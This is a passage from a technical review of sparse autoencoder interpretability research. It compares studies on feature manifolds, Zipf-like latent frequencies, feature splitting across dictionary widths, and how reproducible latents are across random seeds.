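However, every point on these hyperspheres is the same distance from the origin, which amounts to assuming that a feature always has the same strength. When the researchers let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, tiling stopped almost at once. The loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension of the manifold, so a seven-dimensional manifold would use about 14 latents instead of thousands. Two are enough because a latent can't be negative, so each axis needs one for each direction. Michaud, Gorton and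 McGrath consider this result probably the strongest argument against pathological scaling, because Engels and colleagues had seen such variation in strength in real language models.

A likely reason is that a ReLU latent selects part of a manifold by firing only when its reading passes a threshold. On a circle of fixed radius, only points near the latent's direction pass. If strength varies, the threshold no longer picks out one part of the circle. For example, a threshold of 0.9 excludes a point at strength 0.5 in the latent's direction, whose reading is 0.5, but admits a point at strength 2 that lies 60° away, whose reading is 1.

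This reason may not apply to TopK autoencoders, such as those for GPT-4. They keep only the k latents with the highest readings, and if the encoder has no offsets, doubling an activation's strength doubles every reading and leaves the ranking unchanged. A TopK autoencoder could therefore tile by angle even when strength varies, and training might favor this if it freed some of the k active latents for other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath tested only ReLU autoencoders and a variant called JumpReLU, which also uses thresholds.

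Dictionaries trained on real models do spread manifolds over more latents than necessary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of autoencoder, including TopK, on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B. For each of several known manifolds, such as days of the week, colours, temperatures and years, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. Some latents for years fired on years with the same last digit, and others fired on particular decades.

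Bhalla and colleagues call this mixture dilution, because many partly redundant latents share each manifold. Pathological scaling requires the number of latents per manifold to keep rising as dictionaries grow. The study did not measure whether this happens, and its dictionaries were only 8 or 16 times as wide as the layer. A fixed surplus of latents per manifold would only lower D(N)/N by a constant factor.

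Michaud, Gorton and McGrath also looked for signs of tiling in the directions of latents. If thousands of latents covered a low-dimensional manifold, most would have a neighbour pointing almost the same way. They found few such pairs in Gemma Scope dictionaries for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In some dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one dictionary they examined closely, these neighbours were all dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, and the researchers wonder whether the autoencoder had started to tile a manifold with them during training.

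This test is weaker in higher dimensions. If 10,000 directions are scattered at random in seven dimensions, each one's nearest neighbour is typically about 16° away, a similarity of 0.96, so extensive tiling of such a manifold would produce few pairs above 0.97.

### Zipf-like frequencies of latents

The other exponent, α, describes how quickly feature frequencies fall. Only the frequencies of latents can be measured directly, and several studies have found that they roughly follow Zipf's law. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) examined dictionaries released by Gao and colleagues. A Zipf curve accounted for 98.2% of the variation in latent frequency overall and 99.6% between ranks 100 and 20,000. For activations of GPT-2's size, the fitted frequency was proportional to about 1/(i + 6.8), which corresponds to α = 0.

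The offset of 6.8 flattens the curve among the most common latents. Some flattening is unavoidable, because no latent can fire on more than 100% of tokens. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents with 32 active per token, an exact Zipf's law would require the most common latent to fire on 290% of tokens. With the offset, it fires on about 49%.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) found slopes between −1.00 and −1.20 in the middle of the distribution for three TopK dictionaries trained on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. These slopes are exponents of rank, so they correspond to α between 0 and 0.2. The rarest latents fired less often than the fitted line predicted. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied dictionaries for models that search document collections. The latent frequencies were also approximately Zipfian.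 Some latents occurred almost everywhere, and after those, frequency fell more slowly with rank than it does for words.

Ayonrinde also saw a shortfall among the rarest latents and attributed it to training. A latent that seldom fires gets few updates, becomes less useful, and fires even less often until it stops firing altogether. If this explanation is right, the steep end of the curve is weak evidence of how common rare features are.

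Training might produce the rest of the shape too. Ayonrinde speculates that latents that happen to fire often at the start get more updates and become useful on more tokens, much as popular words may spread because people already use them. But he also gives evidence that the features themselves differ in frequency. Autoencoders that he forced to use latents with Zipf-distributed frequencies recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than ones forced to use all latents equally often. This comparison rules out equal frequencies, but other unequal distributions might fit as well as Zipf's law.

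Zipf's law has become a standard assumption. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial features, uses it by default and cites Ayonrinde's work as one reason. Because such benchmarks assume Zipf's law, their results can't be further evidence for it.

### What the Gemma Scope slopes imply about α

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath measured the frequencies of latents ranked 100 to 10,000 in Gemma Scope dictionaries. The slope was −0.74 for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one of about 32,000. They conclude that α would be roughly 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent corresponded to one feature.

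This conclusion doesn't follow from their definition. They define frequencies as falling as i^-(1+α), so the slope is −(1 + α), and slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 give α = −0.26 and α = −0.43. With β = 0.05, their reading would put these dictionaries deep in the pathological regime. But the correct values of α are negative, and so below any positive β, which puts the dictionaries in the other regime. With β = 0.05, the formula for that regime gives between 30% and 46% as many features as latents.

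However, a negative α can't describe an unlimited list of features. The frequencies of all latents add up to L0, the average number active on a token. Likewise, the frequencies of all features add up to the average number present on a token, which has to be finite. Suppose the 16,384 most common features have a slope of −0.74 and an average token has 60 of them. Extending the same line to a billion features would raise the average to about 1,100, and adding more features would keep raising it without limit. The list must therefore end, or the slope must become steeper than −1 among rarer features.

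Zipf's law, with a slope of exactly −1, has a much milder form of the same problem. Going from a million features to a billion raises the average number present by only 48%. The distribution must still cut off or steepen eventually, but that point could lie far beyond the width of any dictionary researchers could train.

The two Gemma Scope slopes also show that latents do not match features one to one. If both dictionaries had one latent for each common feature, their slopes between ranks 100 and 10,000 would be about the same.

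Splitting and tiling can make the slope shallower. If a feature occurs on 10% of tokens and 1,000 latents tile it evenly, firing one at a time, the plot shows 1,000 latents at 0.01% instead of one at 10%. A shallow slope could therefore result from the same tiling that the corrected value of α seems to rule out. Latents that represent combinations of features also distort the plot, as does feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing where a more specific one fires instead.

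### Estimates from the scaling of language models

Another estimate of α doesn't use dictionaries. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses "quanta" as its basic units. These are indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill that a network either has or lacks. Suppose the i-th most common quantum has a frequency proportional to i^-(1+α), networks learn the most common quanta first, and each quantum takes the same number of parameters. Then a language model's loss falls as its parameter count to the power −α. The argument is the same as for a dictionary of single-direction features.

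Published exponents for language models range from 0.07 to 0.34, and Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 for the Pythia family of models. To check this value, they grouped 10,000 of a small model's correct predictions by the parameters each one depended on, treating each group as one skill. When they plotted group size against rank, the slope was about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.083. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the prediction but also with many other slopes.

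Even if the quanta model is right about skills, a skill need not correspond to a single feature; continuing a numbered list, for example, may involve many. The link between loss and frequency also depends on how networks learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that under exact Zipf frequencies the quanta model predicts no power-law improvement with size, but researchers do observe one. Another model of learning in the same paper gives more realistic exponents for the same frequencies. An exponent of 0.07 might therefore arise even if α were 0.

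Brill derives α from a theory of how natural data might be organized, in which neighbouring points in a high-dimensional space join into clusters at random. At a critical density, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^-2.5. Brill concludes that α = 1, but this step mistakenly uses the share of points in clusters of at least a given size instead of the number of such clusters. That number falls as s^-1.5, so the size of the i-th largest cluster is proportional to i^(-2/3) and α = −1/3.

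| Evidence | Measured exponent | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, about 16,000 latents | −0.74 | −0.26 |
| Gemma Scope, about 32,000 latents | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| Latents for GPT-2 (Ayonrinde) | about −1.0 | about 0 |
| Latents for Gemma 2 2B (Peter and Søgaard) | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Loss of language models | −0.07 to −0.34 | 0.07 to 0.34 |
| Groups of predictions (Michaud and colleagues) | −1.24 | 0.24 |

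These estimates are all below 0.5, the value in the simulation with 100 million latents. A smaller α makes pathological scaling less likely, because it requires β to be smaller than α, but it also makes the tail heavier.

### Why error curves can't separate the two exponents

In the model, the exponent for reconstruction error is the smaller of α and β, so a measured exponent could be either one. The fitted exponent for GPT-4 with 32 active latents was 0.163. This could mean that α is about 0.16 and β is larger, in which case the number of features found grows in proportion to width. It could also mean that β is about 0.16 and α is larger. If α were 0.5, for example, the number of features found would grow only as N^0.78.

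Anthropic's frequency threshold has the same ambiguity. The frequency of the rarest feature found should fall as N^-(1+α) in one regime and as N^-(1+β) in the other. A threshold that falls roughly as 1/N therefore implies that the smaller of α and β is near 0, but not which of them is smaller.

The GPT-4 exponent also rises with the number of active latents, from 0.163 at k = 32 to 0.221 at k = 128. The frequencies of features in the network can't depend on a setting of the autoencoder, so α alone doesn't explain the curve. The model of Michaud, Gorton and McGrath places no limit on how many latents can be active at once, so it can't account for this change.

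Differences between layers might help identify the cause. Zaher and colleagues estimated the exponent for every layer of two Gemma 2 models at k = 50. It was roughly 0.15 about five sixths of the way through the models, close to GPT-4's 0.181 at the same relative depth and k, and it was lower in the middle layers. In the 9-billion-parameter model, a single measure of the activations' curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers.

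This correlation is what we might expect if manifolds as well as feature frequencies determined how quickly error falls. But Zaher and colleagues fitted these exponents without allowing for a floor in the error, which makes a curve that is levelling off look like one with a smaller exponent. They think curvature affects the fitted exponent largely by raising this floor. If so, the correlation is not evidence that dictionaries are tiling manifolds at the expense of rare features.

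## Comparing small and large dictionaries of the same model

One way to investigate whether a wider dictionary has found new features or split old ones is to train dictionaries of several widths on the same layer and check which latents in the larger ones have a counterpart in the smaller ones. This is more direct than using an error curve, which can't distinguish the two cases.

### Feature splitting

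Bricken and colleagues saw feature splitting well beyond their base64 latents. In their dictionary of width 512, one latent fired on "the" in mathematical prose and made the model more likely to predict words such as "denominator" and "theorem". At width 16,384, a narrower latent fired on "the" in writing about machine learning and made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

They explained splitting by supposing that a network has clusters of similar features whose directions nearly coincide. A dictionary with too few latents uses one latent as a rough summary of a whole cluster, and a larger dictionary separates the members. Bussmann and Leask give an example consistent with this in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. Their GPT-2 dictionary of width 768 had a latent for weekdays. Their dictionary of width 49,152 had latents for individual days, and the average of those latents' directions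 seemed close to the direction of the weekday latent.

Bricken and colleagues found that latents at one width may merge as well as split to form latents at the next. If latents only split, they would form a tree, and we could estimate the number of features by following every branch to its end.

Larger dictionaries also cover subjects that smaller ones miss. Templeton and colleagues found one, two and eleven San Francisco latents in three successively larger dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet. Near these, the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents, while the smallest had nothing related. To learn about the number of features, we need to know how many of the extra latents cover new subjects and how many split subjects the smaller dictionaries already covered.

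### Stitching two dictionaries together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic. A unit is atomic if it doesn't break down into smaller ones. The researchers trained eight L1-penalized autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and compared them in pairs using a method they devised called SAE stitching.

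1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find the latent in the smaller one with the most similar direction.
2. If their cosine similarity is below 0.7, call the larger dictionary's latent novel. Otherwise, call it a reconstruction latent.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller dictionary one by one.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to all the latents in the smaller dictionary that it resembles. Then, group by group, remove the old latents and put the linked new ones in their place.

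By the end, the smaller dictionary has turned into the larger one. Step 4 replaces latents instead of adding them because a duplicate would count the same information twice. For the earlier activation 3w₁ + 2w₂, a dictionary that contains only w₁ leaves a squared error of 4. Adding a latent for w₂ reduces the error to 0. Adding a second latent for w₁ instead gives a reconstruction of 6w₁ and raises the error to 13.

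Bussmann and Leask separately added each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent dictionary and counted how many lowered the error and how many raised it.

| Type of latent | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 | 879 |

One of the novel latents fired on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller dictionary, for words like "suggest" and "note", had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with it. Where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary.

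Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%, about half of the difference in error between the two dictionaries. It also raised L0. The replacements in step 4 then lowered L0, because the larger dictionary expresses the same information with fewer active latents. Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure for each doubling up to width 12,288 and found novel latents every time. They conclude that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete.

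The proportion of novel latents depends on the criterion. For this pair, it is 43% by cosine similarity, but 59% if a latent counts as novel when adding it lowers the error. Of the 281 reconstruction latents that lowered the error, some may contain new information alongside old, and others may only make up for the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes.

The threshold of 0.7 can also misclassify latents that combine features. A latent that merges two perpendicular features equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so it narrowly counts as a reconstruction latent. One that merges three has a similarity of 0.58 with each and counts as novel, although it adds nothing new. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4 to separate latents that reduce the error from those that increase it.

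### Breaking latents into parts

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

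The meta-latents for the "Einstein" latent included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Those for "Android" included mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a test, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

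The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in larger dictionaries are often combinations of latents from smaller ones, and therefore not atomic.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latent directions. Four meta-latents would explain far less if the directions were random, but the remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein. Latents could also share parts because similar features have similar effects on the model's output, which Bricken and colleagues suggest gives them similar directions. A separate Einstein feature could then point partly towards "scientist" without being a combination of other features.

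Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and they recommend choosing a width to suit the task. When they tested how well a single latent could detect a known property of a text, the best width varied between datasets. They leave open whether canonical units exist, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

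### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues expect more from larger dictionaries. Their recovery principle, unlike their uniqueness theorem, covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. It compares a feature's frequency with T(N), the combined frequency of all features ranked beyond the dictionary's width:

T(N) = p_{N+1} + p_{N+2} + … + p_M.

The dictionary is certain to recover feature i if

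pᵢ ≥ C · T(N).

A feature is recovered if at least one latent has nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. The constant C depends on how close the match must be and on properties of the data, but not on N or M.

The theorem assumes that exactly K features are active on each input, that no feature almost always accompanies another, and that the strengths of the active features vary freely. It also assumes that the dictionary uses at most K latents per input, satisfies restricted isometry, and has an error within a fixed factor of the lowest possible for its width.

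The proof starts by showing that the lowest possible error is at most proportional to T(N), since a dictionary could contain just the N most common features. If feature i's frequency is much higher than this limit, the dictionary with the lowest error must accurately reconstruct most inputs containing that feature, or its total error would exceed the limit.

Next, Peng and colleagues take a set of K features whose combinations the dictionary reconstructs well and show that some set of K latents spans almost the same space. Restricted isometry prevents the best choice of latents from changing much between nearby points. So even if different latents cover different patches of the space, at least one patch relies on a single set, and that patch is enough to determine the whole space. Finally, they compare all the well-reconstructed sets that contain feature i. These sets share only i, and the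 matching sets of latents share only one latent, which must point along the direction of i.

For a power law pᵢ ∝ i^-(1+α) with α > 0, T(N) is proportional to N^-α, so the number of features the theorem guarantees grows as N^(α/(1+α)). The table gives this number with all constant factors set to 1.

| α | Guaranteed features at width 131,072 | Guaranteed features at width 16 million |
|---|---|---|
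| 1 | 362 | 4,000 |
| 0.34 | 20 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 5 |

The theorem guarantees only a negligible part of any dictionary at the values of 0.07 to 0.34 suggested by the scaling of language models, so evidence for the recovery principle has to come from experiments.

### How many directions persist

If dictionaries recover features in order of frequency, the features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on the dictionaries from their coverage tests, whose widths range from 512 to 131,072, doubling at each step. They had trained these dictionaries on about 90 million texts, embedded by Gemini Embedding 2 and by NVIDIA's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B.

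They then paired the latents of each dictionary with those of every larger one, using each latent at most once and requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They counted a latent as persistent if it had a partner in every larger dictionary. As a control, they retrained three of the smaller dictionaries with k = 128. The table shows the share of persistent latents.

| Width | Original k | Gemini, original k | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, original k | Nemotron, k = 128 |
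|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

About 70% of the latents at width 4,096 had a counterpart in all five larger dictionaries. Random directions in thousands of dimensions would practically never reach a similarity of 0.7, so chance can't explain this. Peng and colleagues also compared latents by when they fire instead of by their directions. By that measure, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents at the same width persisted.

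The share was much lower at width 32,768, even though a latent there needed a partner in only two larger dictionaries. Inconsistent training may explain part of the drop, since two Gemini dictionaries of that width with different random seeds shared only 54.5% of their directions. The recovery principle also predicts that rarer features persist less reliably. For widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time.

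### Parent latents that disappear and return

When a broad latent splits, narrower ones replace it and it disappears, which seems to contradict the idea that common features persist. Peng and colleagues predict that the broad latent will return once the dictionary is large enough. They tested this with latents for the first letters of words. The table shows how often the best latent for words beginning with "a" fired on words with each of four beginnings.

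| Width | k | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on most of those words instead. At width 131,072, the dictionary had both the narrow latents and a general one.

Peng and colleagues explain this with what they call a molecular model, in which features are atoms and a latent that mixes several of them is a molecule. Suppose each text mentions either cats or dogs, and activates both a general "pet" feature and the feature for its animal at strength 1. The best directions for the latents depend on how many latents are available for these three features.

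| Latents available | Directions | Latents active on a cat text | Does one latent fire on all pets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | 1 | No |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | 2 | Yes |

The reconstruction is already exact with two latents. Adding a third restores the general "pet" latent but makes two latents active on every text instead of one. If strengths never varied, this change would reduce sparsity without improving reconstruction. It becomes worthwhile when strengths vary, because a text with "pet" at strength 1 and "cat" at strength 2, for example, doesn't fit the fixed mixture "pet + cat".

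On this account, splitting can result from too few active latents as well as from too small a dictionary. This fits the dip for "a" at middle widths, which disappeared once the smaller dictionaries had k = 128. Peng and colleagues suggest that splitting may result mainly from setting k too low.

In the main experiment, k rose together with width, so either could have brought the general latent back. Keeping k at 32 all the way to width 131,072 would separate the two effects, but Peng and colleagues did not do this. Raising k removed the dip, but it also made fewer latents persist in five of the six comparisons, so no single value of k was best by both measures.

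General latents were common in the largest Gemini dictionary. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which a broader latent usually fired whenever a narrower one did. In one chain, a latent for music was broader than one for jazz, which was broader than one for John Coltrane.

### How far the two studies conflict

Leask and colleagues looked for the larger dictionary's latents in the smaller one, while Peng and colleagues looked for the smaller dictionary's latents in the larger one. Their percentages therefore have different denominators. The 2,974 Gemini latents that persisted from width 4,096 make up 73% of that dictionary but only 2.3% of the largest one. Both studies could be right that small dictionaries are incomplete and that most of their latents reappear in larger ones.

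The two studies also differ in what counts as a match. Leask and colleagues let several latents share a counterpart, whereas Peng and colleagues used each latent once. With the threshold of 0.4 for Gemma, two latents 66° apart count as similar, but Peng and colleagues would treat them as unrelated. Even a threshold of 0.7 is lenient, because the direction "pet + cat" has a similarity of 0.71 to "pet" and so could count as a match for the general latent, although it never fires on dogs.

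The two studies largely agree on why latents combine. Leask and colleagues attribute it to the sparsity penalty, and Peng and colleagues attribute it to an overly strict limit on active latents. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while width grew 128-fold. The molecular model predicts combined latents under these conditions, so finding them isn't evidence against the model.

Two studies disagree about whether the latents of small or large dictionaries are the component parts. Leask and colleagues broke latents of a large dictionary into pieces that resemble latents of a small one. Peng and colleagues instead broke latents of small dictionaries into latents of their largest one. For example, one latent in a dictionary of width 4,096 fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues reconstructed its direction from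 17 latents of the largest dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.975. The 17 included separate latents for each of the three meanings.

Neither decomposition proves which latents are basic. In the pet example, "pet + cat" is the sum of "pet" and "cat", but "cat" is also the difference between "pet + cat" and "pet". Peng and colleagues treat the latents at width 131,072 only as stand-ins for atoms, and a wider dictionary might split these further.

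Leask and colleagues think training larger dictionaries is unlikely to produce canonical units, while Peng and colleagues expect it to recover more and more atoms if k is large enough. Nobody has tested these predictions on the same model. The GPT-2 results concern single tokens inside a language model, while the later results concern whole texts in embedding models. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on the residual stream next. One such test would be to train wide GPT-2 dictionaries with several times as many active latents and check whether "Einstein" still breaks into the same parts.

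### Whether new latents stop appearing

Even perfect persistence would not show that a catalogue is nearly complete. If a dictionary of width N always contained exactly the N most common features, every latent would persist at every greater width, whether the network had 200,000 features or infinitely many. A falling share of novel latents as dictionaries grow would be better evidence of convergence.

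We can estimate this share from another experiment by Bussmann and Leask. They started with the 768 latents of their smallest GPT-2 dictionary and went through the larger ones in order of width, adding only latents whose similarity to every latent already collected was below 0.7. The collection had 1,425 latents after the dictionary of width 1,536. Its reported sizes at later stages were 10,485 and 40,214, which appear to correspond to widths of 12,288 and 49,152.

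| Widths of the dictionaries searched | Latents in them | Latents added | Share added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 657 | 43% |
| 3,072 to 12,288 | 21,504 | 9,060 | 42% |
| 24,576 and 49,152 | 73,728 | 29,729 | 40% |

The share hardly fell while width grew 32-fold. It should have fallen much more if the dictionaries had been running out of features or if manifolds had been absorbing most of the new latents. In the pathological regime with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a 32-fold increase in width would cut the share of latents that find new features by about 60%.

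However, some of the latents that Bussmann and Leask added may not represent new features. Their test would accept combinations of three or more old features, dead latents pointing in arbitrary directions, and latents for well-separated parts of a manifold. The dictionaries were also small. The informal d² estimate of a layer's capacity gives about 590,000 features for GPT-2 Small, 12 times the width of the largest dictionary in the table, so the search may have stopped long before a decline would begin.

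## Comparing dictionaries trained with different random seeds or data

A number called the seed determines a dictionary's random starting weights. If a layer has one fixed list of M features and dictionaries recover entries from it, training again with another seed should return the same entries, even if the dictionaries are too narrow for the whole list. If each dictionary contained the N most common features, two runs would agree completely at any width. If each instead contained N features drawn at random from the list, the runs would share a fraction N/M of their latents on average, so the overlap would rise with width.

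The test also depends on training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that as the data grow, a dictionary trained on a random fraction of them comes to match one trained on all of them. They assume that both runs minimize the same loss, that their samples represent the same distribution, that training approaches the lowest possible loss, and that every dictionary with that loss contains the same latents. Two runs could therefore disagree because training reached different imperfect solutions, even if the layer had a definite list of features.

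### Matching latents between runs

Researchers match latents between seeds as they do between widths, by the cosine similarity of their directions, usually with a threshold of 0.7. Some let several latents share a partner, while others use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The choice seems to matter little, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two methods produced nearly identical sets of matched latents.

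The choice of which vectors to compare matters more. Each latent has a direction in the decoder and another in the encoder, and the encoder direction determines when the latent fires. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) count a latent as shared only if it is paired with the same latent in the other dictionary whether they match by encoder or decoder directions, and both similarities are at least 0.7. Most other studies compare only decoder directions.

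### How much two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and the dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Most latents had either a close counterpart or nothing similar, with few cases in between.

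Overlap also fell as they widened the Pythia dictionaries. This contradicts both simple pictures above, in which overlap is complete or rises with width. The decline could mean that the extra latents represent rarer features, which training finds less reliably, or that the dictionaries have more latents than there are features to represent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained dictionaries with surplus latents, using 160 latents for artificial data with 80 features. The latents matched the real features with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other across runs with an average of only 0.77, because each run had several good candidates for the same feature.

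When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds instead of two, about 35% of each dictionary's latents still appeared in no other run. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it much better than one that falls to zero.

Song and colleagues report higher agreement for the same language model, with an average similarity of about 0.80 between two TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents after one-to-one matching. The two results are closer than they look, because the average would also be 0.80 if 75% of latents matched at 0.95 and the rest at 0.35. Song and colleagues also used narrower dictionaries, compared only decoder directions and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. Agreement between their dictionaries varied with latent frequency.

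| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

If dictionaries recovered common features first, we would expect agreement between runs to increase with feature frequency. This pattern also means that agreement is weakest for rare features, which matter most for whether feature counts converge.

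### Sparsity, data and training method

Before Paulo and Belrose's study, dictionaries had seemed much more reproducible. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, although the seed also changed which text each run used. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier comparisons on GPT-2, which showed more than 90% overlap, used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty. In their own tests, L1 dictionaries also agreed more across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, but their L1 dictionaries reconstructed activations less well than TopK ones at similar sparsity.

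Among TopK dictionaries, agreement falls as k rises. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries of 8,192 latents at each of three values of k on Pythia 70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64.2% of latents were stable at k = 64, 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of latents were dead, but even among the live ones, about 16% were stable.

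The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues suggests one reason for the collapse. It requires every set of 2k directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible once 2k exceeds the layer's dimension. This layer has 512 dimensions, so k = 256 is exactly at the limit.

Dictionaries agree more when they are trained on more data. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on between 5 and 50 million activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B and compared them with dictionaries trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens.

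| Activations used | Shared with reference, BatchTopK | Shared with reference, ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million activations, so a flat error curve is weak evidence that the latents have settled. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes an extreme case in which compute is limited and reconstruction can look converged while the similarity between runs is within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries.

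These percentages may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights.

Longer training removes only some of the disagreement between dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 dictionaries on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of latents that almost never reappeared fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

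Other details of training can matter even more. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, also trained TopK dictionaries on the third layer of Pythia 70M. Fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, and fewer than 2% met the strict definition. Adding a penalty on large weights raised the strict share to about 35% of live latents. At k = 40, however, the penalty also cut the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number that met the strict definition rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Lim and colleagues found a 64% match rate on the same layer of the same model, so neither their figure nor Jedryszek and Crook's can be a property of the network alone.

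### Reappearance probability and reproducible subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on a middle layer of GPT-2, with k = 64 and a different seed each time. A latent's reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 runs that contain a latent whose similarity to it is at least 0.7. This probability averaged about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

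Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off sets of stable latents and sets of unstable ones, using four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less.

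As a control, they trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features was much smaller, which suggests that stability in the trained model reflects something the model has learned.

The unstable latents shared some structure. Their directions spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 615 for stable latents. A subspace fitted to one run's unstable latents also fit the unstable latents from other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that latents from different runs often cover the same region of activation space but divide it up differently.

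They showed that this can happen in artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the same activation has many possible descriptions, and each run can learn a different one.

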